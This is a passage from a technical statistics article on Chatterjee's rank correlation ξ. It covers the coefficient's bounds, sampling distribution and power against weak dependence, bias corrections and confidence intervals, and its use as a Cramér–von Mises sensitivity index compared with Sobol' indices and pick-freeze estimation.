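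Taking the square root does not restore the sign. In *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2026) propose a signed counterpart to ξ that equals Spearman's coefficient when the variables are continuous. For any variables, it reaches 1 exactly when Y is a non-decreasing function of X. Like ξ, it is asymmetric, and they show that it has to be. If Y is X rounded to a few grades, X determines Y but Y does not determine X, so the measure must be 1 in the first direction and less than 1 in the second.

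### How much variance X explains

Researchers often want to know what share of the variation in Y a variable X explains. For ranks, that share is the copula correlation ratio, η, which is the variance of Y's average position at each X divided by the total variance of Y's position, V. *The exact Spearman rho-footrule region via optimal transport*, a paper from August 2026, works out how far ξ constrains η.

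The link is that both quantities describe the same two draws:

ξ = 1 − 3 E|V − V′| and η = 1 − 6 E(V − V′)².

ξ uses the average gap, while η uses the average squared gap. η is also the limit of the squared version of the coefficient from the previous section. Because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, η is at most 1 − (2/3)(1 − ξ)². A separate argument shows that η can't exceed 2ξ. The August paper tightens the first upper bound and adds a lower bound. The table lists that paper's bounds next to the range for Spearman's coefficient from Ansari and Rockel's formula.

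| ξ | Largest possible Spearman coefficient, in either direction | Bounds on the share of rank variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0 to 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.09 to 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.52 to 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.80 to 0.99 |

So a high ξ implies a high share of explained rank variance, but a moderate ξ implies very little. For example, the share is zero for the reversed parabola, ξ(Y, X) with Y = X², where ξ = 0.25. Knowing Y narrows X to two candidates but explains none of the variance in X's rank.

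The exact limits remain an open problem. The paper shows that the upper bound is slightly too high, and the relations constructed so far fill about 81% of the area between the bounds. At ξ = 0.5, for instance, the lowest share in any known relation is 0.19, while the lower bound is 0.09.

### Different relations with the same ξ

Since ξ depends only on the average gap between two outputs, very different patterns can share a value. Limbach compares three that all have ξ = 0.25:

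- Normal variables with a correlation of about 0.64, which form a single elongated cloud.
- A relation in which a third of the points lie exactly on a curve and the rest scatter above it.
- A relation in which the position of Y is either that of X or that of X shifted by half the range (wrapping round at the end), with equal probability, so the points form parallel lines.

The average gap is 25 percentile points in each. In the last relation the gap is either 0 or 50 points, while in the normal cloud it varies continuously and is never 0.

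To separate such cases, Limbach replaces the single number with two functions of a distance t between 0 and 1. One is φ(t), the probability that the two outputs lie within t of each other, P(|V − V′| ≤ t). The other accumulates the first:

κ(t) = 1 − 3 ∫₀ᵗ (1 − φ(s)) ds.

The function κ starts at 1 and ends at κ(1) = ξ. Under independence φ(t) is 2t − t², and under functional dependence it is 1 everywhere. φ(0) is the probability that two outputs at the same X are equal, which is 0, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three relations.

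φ(0) is easy to misread as the share of observations that follow a function, and so is ξ. Suppose Y has the same position as X with probability α and is otherwise unrelated to it. Two outputs coincide only if both follow the line, so φ(0) is α², and in this case ξ is α² too. If half the observations follow the line, ξ is 0.25.

Adding structure can lower ξ. Suppose half the observations lie on the rising line and the rest are noise. Moving half of the noisy observations onto an exactly falling line reduces ξ from 0.25 to 0.1875, according to Limbach's formula for this mixture, α² − αβ + β², where α and β are the shares on the rising and falling lines. ξ falls despite the reduced noise because observations with neighboring inputs often lie on different lines, where their outputs can be far apart.

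In practice, Limbach uses φ to check data. In a public wine data set of 21,000 rows, he estimated ξ at about 0.43 for the dependence of a wine's sulphates on its total sulphur dioxide. An ordinary scatterplot showed no obvious curve, but about 9% of the neighbouring pairs had almost identical ranks, which is odd for continuous measurements. The file mixes real wines with synthetically generated ones, and the excess of near-identical pairs almost disappeared in the original measurements. As with Galton's peas, part of the dependence probably came from the way the file was made, which could not be seen from ξ alone.

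### Why other measures lack one of the two ends

Many measures of association are exact at only one end of the scale. *Convexity and measures of statistical association* (Borgonovo, Figalli and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference between these measures and ξ to a geometric property. It considers measures that take a chosen distance between the distribution of Y at each value of X and the overall distribution of Y, then average it over X. For ξ, the distance is the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions, averaged over the values of Y. For continuous Y, the largest possible result is 1/6, and dividing the result by 1/6 gives ξ.

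Such a rule is convex if the distance to a half-and-half mixture of two distributions is never more than the average of the distances to each. Losing information, for example by merging two categories of X, mixes distributions, so convexity ensures that coarser information never raises the measure. Convexity also ensures that independence gives the minimum and functional dependence the maximum, but other relations might reach the same values. Excluding them requires two separate strictness conditions.

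For zero to mean independence, the inequality must be strict whenever two different distributions mix to give the overall distribution of Y. If X is a coin flip, and heads and tails produce different distributions of Y, a measure without this strictness could assign both distributions a distance of zero and miss the dependence. The correlation ratio, which is the share of the variance of Y explained by its average at each X, fails because it compares only means, so it treats two distributions with the same mean and different spreads as identical.

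For the maximum to mean functional dependence, the inequality must be strict for mixtures of two single values. The measure must be lower when X narrows Y down to two candidates than when X determines Y. Mutual information doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does the measure based on total variation, which is half the area between two density curves. When Y is continuous, total variation already reaches its maximum when X leaves only two possible values. The rule behind ξ passes both tests. At any threshold between the two candidates, the conditional probability is 1/2 instead of 0 or 1, and the mixture scores lower because squaring is strictly convex.

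In an example from Borgonovo and colleagues, Y = X₁X₂, where X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1 and X₂ is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing X₁ leaves two possible outputs, X₁ and −X₁. The correlation ratio between X₁ and Y is 0, as if they were independent, and the total variation measure is 1, as if X₁ determined Y. Two outputs drawn at the same X₁ coincide half the time and otherwise lie half the range apart on average, so the average gap is 1/4 of the range. ξ(X₁, Y) is 1 minus three times this gap, or 0.25.

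For the other input, ξ(X₂, Y) is 0. Y is uniform between −1 and 1 whether X₂ is −1 or 1, so the two are independent, even though computing the product requires X₂. A value of 0 means that Y does not depend on that variable alone, but the variable may still matter in combination with others.

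## Sampling error and the power to detect weak dependence

When X and Y are independent, ξ is 0, but ξₙ rarely is. In 100 unrelated pairs, some neighbours have similar Y ranks by chance, and ξₙ may be 0.05 or −0.08. An analyst needs to know how often chance alone produces a value as large as 0.05 before treating it as evidence of dependence.

### The distribution under independence

Chatterjee proved that if X and Y are independent and Y is continuous, √n·ξₙ is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 2/5 in large samples. The standard deviation of ξₙ is then about 0.632/√n, whatever the distributions of X and Y.

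The 2/5 comes from the variance of the gaps between neighbours. Let V and V′ be the positions of two neighbours within the distribution of Y. Under independence both are uniform between 0 and 1, and the gap |V − V′| has variance 1/18. Part of this variance comes only from where each output lies, since an extreme output tends to be further from its neighbour than one near the middle. But a sample without ties contains every rank from 1 to n exactly once, so this part cancels in the sum of the gaps. It amounts to 1/180 for each of the two outputs, which leaves 1/18 − 2/180 = 2/45. The factor of 3 in the formula for ξₙ multiplies the variance by 9, and 9 × 2/45 is 2/5.

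Only large positive values of the coefficient count as evidence of dependence, so the test is one-sided. At the 5% level, the threshold is 1.645 × 0.632/√n, or about 0.104 for 100 observations. The preprint of Chatterjee's paper gives 0.066 for the same case. It appears to use the variance, 2/5, as the standard deviation, since 1.645 × 0.4/10 is 0.066. An analyst who used 0.066 would wrongly find dependence in about 15% of samples of independent variables, not 5%.

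The normal approximation is accurate even in small samples. Chatterjee simulated ten thousand samples of 20 observations each and found that the histogram of the coefficient closely matched the predicted curve. For untied data at n = 20, the exact standard deviation is 0.132 and the approximation gives 0.141, so a test based on the approximation is slightly too strict.

If Y has only a few possible values, the variance changes. For a Y that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, such as a classifier's yes-or-no output, the variance is 1, and the threshold for 100 observations rises to about 0.164. For such cases, Chatterjee gives a variance estimate that takes no longer to compute than ξₙ.

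### Weak dependence

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a dependence that exists. For any fixed dependence, the power of the test based on ξₙ approaches 1 as the sample grows, because ξₙ converges to a positive number while the threshold shrinks towards zero. To find out how much data it takes to detect a weak dependence, statisticians let the dependence weaken as the sample grows and ask how fast it can weaken before the test starts to miss it. With Pearson's coefficient and normal data, the correlation can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so detecting a correlation a tenth as large takes a hundred times as much data.

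Shi, Drton and Han (2020), in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, proved that the power of ξₙ falls to the level of the test against two standard families of dependence that weaken like 1/√n. A 5% test then detects the dependence no more often than it rejects independence when X and Y are independent. Three older rank measures keep their power against these families: Hoeffding's D, Blum–Kiefer–Rosenblatt's R, and Bergsma–Dassios–Yanagimoto's τ*. D and R average the squared difference between the joint distribution function of X and Y and the one they would have under independence, and τ* compares patterns in sets of four points.

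In one of their simulations, the correlation between two normal variables fell from about 0.18 at 500 observations to 0.04 at 10,000. The power of ξₙ fell from 10% to below 5%, while D detected the dependence about 95% of the time throughout. Recent algorithms have also removed most of ξₙ's speed advantage over D, with a thousand calculations on 10,000 observations taking 3.1 seconds for ξₙ and 3.3 seconds for D.

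ξₙ detected some relations more often than D in tests by Shi and colleagues, although they conclude that D, R and τ* beat it in every setting they tried. With 500 observations, ξₙ detected a W-shaped relation in 72% of samples and a cosine in 69%, compared with 65% and 64% for D. The order reversed as the sample grew and the relation weakened. At 10,000 observations, ξₙ detected each relation in about 10% of samples, while D detected each in more than 70%.

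Cao and Bickel (2020), in *Correlations with Tailored Extremal Properties*, reached the same conclusion by calculating Pitman efficiency, which compares a test with the best possible one for a given family of weak relations. The best test scores each observation by how much more likely the dependence makes it, then adds up the scores. The efficiency of ξₙ is its squared correlation with that sum, in large samples under independence. They found that it is exactly zero. This is because the part of a gap due to each output's own position cancels, as in the calculation of 2/5, and what remains is uncorrelated with anything computed from one observation at a time.

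A zero efficiency doesn't say how strong a relation must be before ξₙ detects it. Auddy, Deb and Nandy (2021), in *Exact Detection Thresholds for Chatterjee's Correlation*, supplied the answer. They showed that for weak dependence √n(ξₙ − ξ) is still approximately normal with variance 2/5, under mild conditions, so the power of the 5% test is about

1 − Φ(1.645 − √n·ξ/0.632),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The test therefore works when ξ is well above 1/√n. But for weakly correlated normal variables ξ is about 0.55ρ², so the correlation ρ has to be well above n^(−1/4), which shrinks much more slowly than 1/√n. The table applies their formula to normal data, with a two-sided 5% test of Pearson's coefficient for comparison.

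| Observations | 5% threshold for ξₙ | Correlation that ξₙ detects with 80% power | Correlation that Pearson's coefficient detects with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

Detecting a correlation half as large takes 4 times as many observations with Pearson's coefficient and 16 times as many with ξₙ. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780 observations with Pearson's coefficient and about 81,000 with ξₙ.

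The same squaring applies when only a small share of the observations show the dependence. If 10% of all observations lie on a rising line and the two variables are unrelated in the rest, ξ is 0.1² = 0.01, and the test needs about 25,000 observations to reach 80% power.

At 100 observations, the smallest correlation ξₙ can detect is about twice the smallest that Pearson's coefficient can detect, and at 100,000 it is about ten times as large. More data therefore widens the gap between the two coefficients for weak relations. Chatterjee calls low power against smooth relations the coefficient's only disadvantage, and says it matters only in small samples because every test is powerful in large ones. That is right for a relation whose strength stays fixed as the sample grows.

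### The cost of comparing only one neighbour

Both D and ξₙ (at about 0.55ρ²) are proportional to ρ² when the correlation is weak, so their difference in power comes from the noise. Under independence, D varies by an amount of order 1/n, and ξₙ by an amount of order 1/√n. The signal therefore stands out from the noise once ρ exceeds about 1/√n for D, but ρ has to exceed about n^(−1/4) for ξₙ.

ξₙ is noisy because it uses so few comparisons. It compares each point only with the next one in the sorted data, so a sample of 1,000 observations contributes 999 differences out of the 499,500 pairs it contains.

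Lin and Han (2021), in *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, therefore compare each point with the next M points to its right. In their simulations with 1,000 observations and a normal correlation of about 0.16, the power rose quickly with M:

| Test | Power |
|---|---|
| M = 1 | 18% |
| M = 20 | 85% |
| M = 100 | 98% |
| M = 200 | 99.7% |
| Pearson's coefficient | 99.9% |

The first figure is close to the 17% that the formula from Auddy and colleagues predicts. In theory, the smallest detectable correlation shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√n as M approaches n in order of magnitude, but a fixed M doesn't achieve this. With 5,000 observations and a correlation of 0.07, M = 200 detected the dependence in 90% of cases, while Pearson's coefficient still detected it in nearly all.

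Computing time grows roughly in proportion to M, the number of neighbours. For 1,000 observations, it rose from 0.3 milliseconds with one neighbour to 26 milliseconds with 200. The simple p-value is also unavailable for larger M, because Lin and Han proved a normal limit under independence only for M well below n^(1/4), which is less than 6 for 1,000 observations. They instead obtain p-values for larger M by recomputing the coefficient on random orderings of the ranks.

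A more serious drawback is bias of order M/n. With 1,000 observations and M = 200, Lin and Han's formulas give a perfectly rising line a coefficient of 0.86 and a perfectly falling line only 0.36, although ξ is 1 for both. Points at the right-hand end have fewer than M neighbours to their right, and the formula compares these points with themselves in place of the missing neighbours, so the result depends on whether Y is high or low at that end. To reduce the effect on the test, Lin and Han compute the coefficient for both Y and −Y and take the larger value.

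The bias also accounts for part of the gain in power. When M is large, the average coefficient contains a term proportional to ρ, which for a weak correlation is much larger than ρ². This term helps detect a straight-line trend, but it is less clear whether it would help with a parabola, and Lin and Han's power analysis and simulations cover only normal data. A version with many neighbours is best used only for testing, with the original ξₙ as the measure of strength.

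A less demanding remedy is to run a classical test alongside ξₙ. Cao and Bickel showed that under independence ξₙ and Spearman's coefficient are approximately independent of each other in large samples. An analyst can therefore test each at the 2.5% level and keep the overall false alarm rate just under 5%. Spearman's coefficient can detect weak monotone trends, and ξₙ can detect relations that rise and fall.

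### A simple bias reduction

The original coefficient is also biased when the relation is strong, because its maximum in small samples is below 1. Dalitz and colleagues correct for this by dividing ξₙ by its maximum for the observed Y values. Without ties, this multiplies ξₙ by (n + 1)/(n − 2), which is about 1.03 for 100 observations.

The corrected coefficient is exactly 1 for a monotone relation without noise. For other curves, the correction removes only part of the shortfall from 1. It raises the coefficient from 0.3125 to 0.5 for the seven-point parabola and from 0.94 to 0.97 for the 101-point version. For a curve with 16 rising and falling stretches, the coefficient might be as low as 0.52 with 100 observations, and the correction would raise it only to 0.54.

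The correction hardly changes the coefficient when it is near zero. It can't improve the power of the test, because the threshold has to be multiplied by the same factor.

### Confidence intervals

The variance of 2/5 applies under independence and, approximately, under very weak dependence. A confidence interval around a coefficient of 0.4 requires the variance for that particular relation. Chatterjee had no theory for dependent variables, but his simulations suggested that ξₙ is approximately normal under dependence too. In his simulation of the lamp, with ξ = 0.375 and samples of 1,000 observations, the standard deviation of ξₙ was 0.040, so a single sample could give 0.30 or 0.45.

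Others have since proved the normal limit. Chhaibi, Gamboa and Pellegrini (2026), in *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis*, credit the earlier proofs to Lin and Han and to Kroll. They give a shorter, unified proof and what they believe is the first explicit formula for the limiting variance of ξ.

The method treats the output as Y = f(X, ε), where ε stands for everything other than X that affects Y. It fixes all the X values first and then reveals the values of ε one at a time. After suitable adjustments, the running total becomes a martingale, a process whose expected next change is always zero. Martingales have well-developed limit theorems.

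The same method covers a related estimator of the first-order Sobol' index, the share of the output's variance explained by its mean at each X. This estimator multiplies the outputs of neighbours instead of subtracting their ranks. Chhaibi and colleagues prove a normal limit when f is bounded and X has no ties, but the limit is centred below the true index by Δₙ/(2 Var(Y)), where Δₙ is the average squared difference between the mean outputs at neighbouring X values. This shortfall becomes negligible unless the mean output fluctuates too wildly with X, in which case an interval that ignores it will be centred too low. The limiting variance depends on the mean and spread of Y at each X, which an analyst has to estimate from the data.

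The bootstrap, which many analysts would use instead, fails badly for ξₙ. They would draw n rows from the data at random with replacement, recompute the coefficient, repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results. But a row can enter the new sample several times, and its copies share the same X and Y, so sorting by X puts them side by side with a rank difference of zero.

A bootstrap sample contains on average about 63% of the original rows, so about 37% of its neighbouring pairs are copies of the same row. If the original coefficient is 0, the bootstrap values centre on about 0.37, and if it is 0.5, they centre on about 0.68. With 1,000 independent observations and a true value of 0, the bootstrap interval would almost never contain 0.

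Subsampling avoids duplicate rows by drawing m of the n rows without replacement. The analyst computes the coefficient on many such subsamples, takes the standard deviation of these coefficients and multiplies it by √(m/n) to allow for the larger full sample. For 500 rows out of 10,000, the factor is 0.22. The method relies on the normal limit, and m must be large but still a small fraction of n. The coefficient's maximum possible value is lower in small samples, so when the relation is strong, subsample coefficients tend to fall below the full-sample value. Dividing each coefficient by its maximum possible value reduces the discrepancy.

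If the data come from a model that takes little compute to run, the analyst can run several fresh batches instead of resampling and see how much ξₙ varies between them.

### Testing many inputs

An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. Suppose an analyst varies the pixels independently, runs the model 1,000 times and tests each pixel at the 5% level. If none of them affects the output, about 39 (784 × 0.05) will still pass the test on average, and the number will usually be between 27 and 51. Ranking the pixels without testing them doesn't avoid the problem, because each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the largest of the 784 will typically be about 0.06 by chance.

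A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%. The level for each pixel is then about 0.006%, which raises the threshold from about 0.033 to about 0.077.

The higher threshold makes weak effects even harder to find. A ξ of 0.077 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between jointly normal variables. In a linear model with independent normal inputs, the squared correlations between the inputs and the output add up to at most 1, so no more than seven inputs can have correlations that strong. If all 784 pixels contributed equally, each would have a correlation of 0.036 and a ξ of about 0.0007. That is far below either threshold, so the test would probably find none of them even though they all affect the output.

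The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the expected share of false positives among the selected inputs, rather than the chance of getting any. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × k/784, where k is its place in the order. It then selects the input with that p-value and all inputs before it.

Chatterjee used this procedure on data from 4,381 yeast genes. Biologists had recorded the genes' activity at 23 time points to find those that follow the cell cycle. If no gene's activity varied with time, testing each gene at the 5% level would have produced about 219 false positives. With the expected share of false discoveries set at 5%, ξₙ selected 586 genes, including 215 that none of four competing tests selected. He plotted the six most significant of these 215 and a random six, and all of them oscillated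 clearly. He also plotted a random six of the genes that another test selected but ξₙ did not, and these showed only slight trends or changes in spread.

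## The coefficient as a sensitivity index

Sensitivity analysis long relied on rerunning a model with some of its inputs changed. Analysts can do this because they choose the inputs, whereas the biologists who studied yeast could only observe the genes' activity. The main attraction of Chatterjee's coefficient in this field is that it doesn't require these reruns.

The model is Y = f(X₁, …, Xₚ), where the p inputs are independent random variables. The model adds no noise, so the inputs together determine Y. A sensitivity index measures how much one input, or a group of inputs, contributes to Y.

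### Shares of variance

The most widely used indices divide up the variance of the output. The first-order Sobol' index of Xᵢ, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

Averaging the output over all the other inputs gives one average for each fixed value of Xᵢ. The numerator measures how much this average varies as Xᵢ changes. An index of 0.3 means that this variation accounts for 30% of the output's variance.

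The first-order indices often add up to less than 1, because inputs can also act in combination. For a pair of inputs, the interaction index Sᵢⱼ is the share of variance explained by the average output given both Xᵢ and Xⱼ, minus Sᵢ and Sⱼ. Larger groups have interaction indices too, and for independent inputs the first-order and interaction indices together sum to 1. With p inputs there are 2ᵖ − 1 of these indices, more than a million when p = 20. Iooss and Lemaître advise against estimating any beyond pairs, and say that with many inputs analysts in practice compute only the first-order and total indices.

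The total Sobol' index of Xᵢ adds up every index that involves Xᵢ, alone or in combination. It can also be written as

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y),

which is the share of variance that remains, on average, when every input except Xᵢ is known. Tᵢ is never smaller than Sᵢ. The total indices of different inputs can add up to more than 1, since each interaction counts once for every input that takes part in it.

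### The Cramér–von Mises index

A Sobol' index of either kind is built on variance, and the first-order index registers an input only if it moves the average output. Gamboa and colleagues consider Sobol' indices less suitable when the user cares about the median, the quantiles or the extremes. The Cramér–von Mises index compares whole distributions instead. Let F(t) be the probability that Y is at most t, and Fᵢ(t) the same probability when Xᵢ is known. The index is

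∫ E[(Fᵢ(t) − F(t))²] dF(t) / ∫ F(t)(1 − F(t)) dF(t).

The average of Fᵢ(t) over Xᵢ is F(t), so the expectation in the numerator is the variance of Fᵢ(t). The denominator contains the variance of a variable that is 1 when Y ≤ t and 0 otherwise. The population formula for ξ(Xᵢ, Y) is the same, except that it uses Y ≥ t instead of Y ≤ t. For a continuous output, this difference replaces each probability by 1 minus itself, which doesn't change the variances. The Cramér–von Mises index of a single real-valued input is therefore ξ(Xᵢ, Y).

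At each threshold, the ratio of the two variances is the first-order Sobol' index of a yes-or-no output. So ξ is a weighted average of these indices, with the most weight on thresholds near the median of Y.

Chhaibi and colleagues note that researchers working on computer experiments arrived at the index in 2018, independently of Dette and his co-authors. The index is also defined for a group of inputs, where Fᵢ(t) becomes the probability given the whole group. ξₙ can't estimate the index for a group directly, because computing ξₙ requires sorting the runs by one number.

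### Pick-freeze and its cost

The standard way to estimate either kind of index is pick-freeze. For the first-order Sobol' index of Xᵢ it has three steps:

1. Draw n sets of inputs at random, run the model on each and record the outputs Y.
2. In each set, keep the value of Xᵢ, redraw all the other inputs and run the model again. Call the new outputs Y′.
3. Divide the covariance of Y and Y′ by the variance of Y.

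Once Xᵢ is fixed, Y and Y′ are independent draws with the same mean, so their overall covariance comes only from Xᵢ and equals Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]). The index is 0 if Xᵢ has no effect, because Y′ is then unrelated to Y, and 1 if only Xᵢ matters, because the rerun then reproduces Y. For the Cramér–von Mises index, the analyst applies the same steps to the yes-or-no outputs and uses another n runs to supply the thresholds.

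All inputs share the runs from step 1, but step 2 needs new runs for each input. Estimating all p first-order indices therefore takes (p + 1)n runs, or (p + 2)n with the Cramér–von Mises indices included. Gamboa and colleagues give the example of a model with 99 inputs and a budget of 1,000 runs, which leaves a sample of 10 for each index. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating one index with an uncertainty of 10% can take 10,000 runs, which is about a week of computing at one minute per run.

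Replicated designs, which rearrange the same input values in a second sample, cut the requirement to 2n model runs for all the first-order and pairwise indices together, according to *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023). With these designs, the number of runs needed for the total indices still grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

Pick-freeze also needs runs in matched pairs, so an engineer can't use it on an archive of 5,000 old simulations unless they were planned that way.

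### One sample for every input

Gamboa and colleagues avoid the reruns by taking the second output from the same sample. They sort the runs by Xᵢ. Neighbouring runs then have nearly the same Xᵢ, while their other inputs are independent draws, so a neighbour's output can stand in for Y′. The analyst can sort the same runs again to score another input, so a single sample of n runs serves all p inputs. With 99 inputs and 1,000 runs, for example, each input is scored using all 1,000 runs.

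Let N(j) be the run that follows run j in the order of Xᵢ, with the last run followed by the first. The documentation page UQpy's *Chatterjee indices*, from a Python library for uncertainty quantification, has a small example. If five runs have the X values 22, 74, 44, 11 and 1, their partners are runs 3, 5, 2, 1 and 4. The estimate of the first-order Sobol' index is

[(1/n) Σ Yⱼ·Y_N(j) − Ȳ²] / [(1/n) Σ Yⱼ² − Ȳ²],

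where Ȳ is the average output. The denominator is the sample variance of Y. A little algebra turns the whole expression into 1 minus half the average squared difference between neighbouring outputs, divided by the variance. ξₙ has the same build, with absolute differences between ranks in place of squared differences between outputs.

The two estimators are special cases of one result. For any bounded functions g and h, the average of g(Yⱼ)·h(Y_N(j)) converges to the expectation of E[g(Y) | Xᵢ]·E[h(Y) | Xᵢ]. This gives the Sobol' index when both functions are the output itself, and the Cramér–von Mises index when both indicate which side of a threshold the output falls on and the result is averaged over thresholds. Chhaibi and colleagues found algebraically that the second estimator differs from Chatterjee's ξₙ only by an amount of order 1/n, mostly because the two formulas treat the last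 run differently.

That last run can matter in a small sample. On a straight line, pairing the largest X with the smallest adds one very large difference, so the Sobol' estimate is only 0.25 for seven evenly spaced points, compared with 0.94 for 101 points. The estimate for the seven-point parabola is higher, at 0.58, because its two ends are at nearly the same height.

UQpy implements both estimators in its ChatterjeeSensitivity class. By default, the class runs the model 1,000 times, but it also accepts existing inputs and outputs. It can return the Sobol' indices from the same runs. In the parameter list, these indices are described as coming from pick-and-freeze samples, but the documented formula is rank-based. The class can also compute bootstrap confidence intervals, which are too high for ξ if the resampling duplicates rows.

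### How accurate the estimates are

Gamboa and colleagues' central limit theorem for the Sobol' estimator assumes that X₁ is uniform on [0, 1] and that f is twice differentiable in X₁, with f and its first two derivatives bounded. The error multiplied by √n then approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance they give explicitly. If X₁ has another distribution, the conditions must hold after it is rescaled to be uniform. A model that jumps when an input crosses a threshold does not meet these conditions. Neither does a linear model with a normally distributed input, because its output is unbounded. Chhaibi and colleagues have since dropped the differentiability requirement, but the downward shift described earlier is then possible. They also mention a 2023 erratum that addressed problems in the original variance.

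To compare the two methods, Gamboa and colleagues use a linear model, Y = αX₁ + X₂ + … + Xₚ, with inputs uniform on [0, 1]. They calculate how much each method's estimate of E[E[Y | X₁]²], the part of the index that is hard to estimate, varies in large samples. With α = 1, their formulas give the following variances (before division by the sample size):

| | 2 inputs | 7 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-freeze, sample of n for each index | 0.53 | 16.7 |
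| Pick-freeze, same total number of runs as the rank method | 1.58 | 133 |
| Rank method | 0.71 | 29.0 |

For samples of equal size, pick-freeze is more accurate than Chatterjee's coefficient because it reruns the model at the same value of the input instead of using the output from a neighbouring sample point. But pick-freeze has to divide its runs among the inputs, so it is less accurate for the same total number of runs, and the gap widens as the number of inputs grows.

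Gamboa and colleagues also compare the variance of the rank method with the smallest variance that any estimator could reach from a single sample, and find little difference. With seven inputs, the rank method's variance is 29.0 and the minimum is 28.8. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because both figures depend on the average level of Y, and adding a constant to Y changes them without changing the Sobol' index. For the index itself, the rank method's variance is 1.13 and the minimum is 0.40. With 1,000 runs and a true value of 1/7, or 0.14, the standard error would be 0.034 for the rank method and 0.020 for the best possible estimator. The rank method is less accurate than the estimators that reach the minimum, but its formula fits on one line. *Asymptotic efficiency for Sobol' and Cramér-von Mises indices under two designs* (2024) also points out that those estimators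 usually require few inputs or a very smooth relation between the inputs and the average output.

A harder test is the Sobol' g-function, a standard benchmark that multiplies together one factor for each input:

Y = ∏ (|4Xᵢ − 2| + i) / (1 + i).

Each factor is V-shaped, so Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are zero for every input. The point of the V also breaks the smoothness condition of the theorem. With six inputs, the true first-order indices run from 0.46 for X₁ down to 0.04 for X₆. Gamboa and colleagues gave each method 700 runs and repeated the experiment 500 times. For X₁, the mean squared error was 0.0096 with pick-freeze and 0.0010 with the rank method, or typical errors of about 0.10 and 0.03. For the other inputs, the rank method's mean squared error was about six times lower than that of pick-freeze. Its typical error for X₆ was 0.04, as large as the index, so 700 runs were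 enough to find the leading inputs but not to measure the weak ones.

For a real application, Gamboa and colleagues used a model of how brain activity regulates blood flow. The model has 67 state variables and 160 uncertain parameters, most of which vary by up to 10% either way. Its output is the average of one state variable over time. They estimated the Cramér–von Mises index of every parameter with the rank method and compared the results with the coefficients of a linear regression. The same three parameters were the most important under both methods, but more of the others appeared unimportant in the regression.

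Earlier work had shown that a linear formula approximates this output well, so the agreement is reassuring but doesn't test the new method on outputs that a linear formula can't approximate, where it would be needed. Sampling error may explain the difference among the weak parameters. Gamboa and colleagues don't state the number of runs, but with 1,000 runs, the largest ξₙ among 157 parameters with no effect would typically be about 0.05.

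### From one input to several

In the first version of the paper, a preprint of March 2020, Gamboa and colleagues said that a single sample could provide Sobol' indices of every order, along with Shapley effects, which divide the variance of each interaction among the inputs involved. (For independent inputs, a Shapley effect lies between the first-order and the total index.) The version published in *Bernoulli* in 2022 drops both claims. It keeps the first-order Sobol' and Cramér–von Mises indices and some related indices, and adds the central limit theorem.

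For a group of inputs, the preprint proposed replacing sorting with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. With one input, sorting already gives the shortest route. With two, each run is a point in a plane, and its neighbour is the next point on the trip.

Neighbouring runs are farther apart when the group contains more inputs. Among 1,000 runs, neighbours are about 0.001 of the range apart for one input, 0.03 for two and 0.25 for five. A distant neighbour's inputs are too different for its output to be a good substitute for a rerun. The resulting bias grows with the number of inputs in the group. Chhaibi and colleagues describe it as a major drawback of such estimators and say that it spoils the rate of convergence in the central limit theorem. Researchers are still working on how to correct it.

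### Two models that hide their inputs

The restriction to single inputs matters because an input can influence the output without showing any effect on its own, as two small models illustrate.

Let Y = X₁X₂, with both inputs uniform on [−1, 1]. Whatever the value of X₁, the average of Y is 0 because X₂ averages 0, so the first-order Sobol' index of X₁ is 0. But X₁ controls the spread of Y, and the coefficient ξ detects this effect. When X₁ is 0.1, Y stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and when X₁ is 1, Y can be anything from −1 to 1.

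To calculate it, take a threshold t between 0 and 1. If |X₁| is larger than t, the probability that Y is at most t is 1/2 + t/(2|X₁|). Otherwise it is 1. The variance of this probability over X₁ is

t/2 − t²/4 − t²(1 − ln t)²/4,

and negative thresholds give the same values by symmetry. The density of Y is −(ln |t|)/2, and averaging the variance over that distribution gives 1/72. The denominator of ξ is 1/6 for any continuous output, so ξ(X₁, Y) = 6/72 = 1/12, or about 0.083.

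That is a small value for an input needed to compute the output. A 5% test needs about 360 runs to detect this dependence with 80% power, according to the approximate power formula for weak dependence. In the similar model from Borgonovo and colleagues, where X₂ was only a random sign, ξ did not detect X₂ at all.

In the next model, ξ is zero for each input, even though the two inputs together determine the output completely. Let Y = (X₁ + X₂) mod 1, the part of the sum after the decimal point, with X₁ and X₂ independent and uniform on [0, 1]. If X₁ is 0.3 and X₂ is 0.9, the sum is 1.2 and Y is 0.2. For any fixed value of X₁, adding it to X₂ shifts the uniform distribution by that amount, and the part that passes 1 wraps around to 0. The result is again uniform on [0, 1]. Y therefore has the same distribution for every value of X₁, so it is independent of X₁ and ξ(X₁, Y) = 0. The same argument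 gives ξ(X₂, Y) = 0.

The table adds an ordinary sum for comparison.

| Model | First-order Sobol' index of each input | ξ of each input | Total Sobol' index of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂, uniform on [0, 1] | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| X₁X₂, uniform on [−1, 1] | 0 | 0.083 | 1 |
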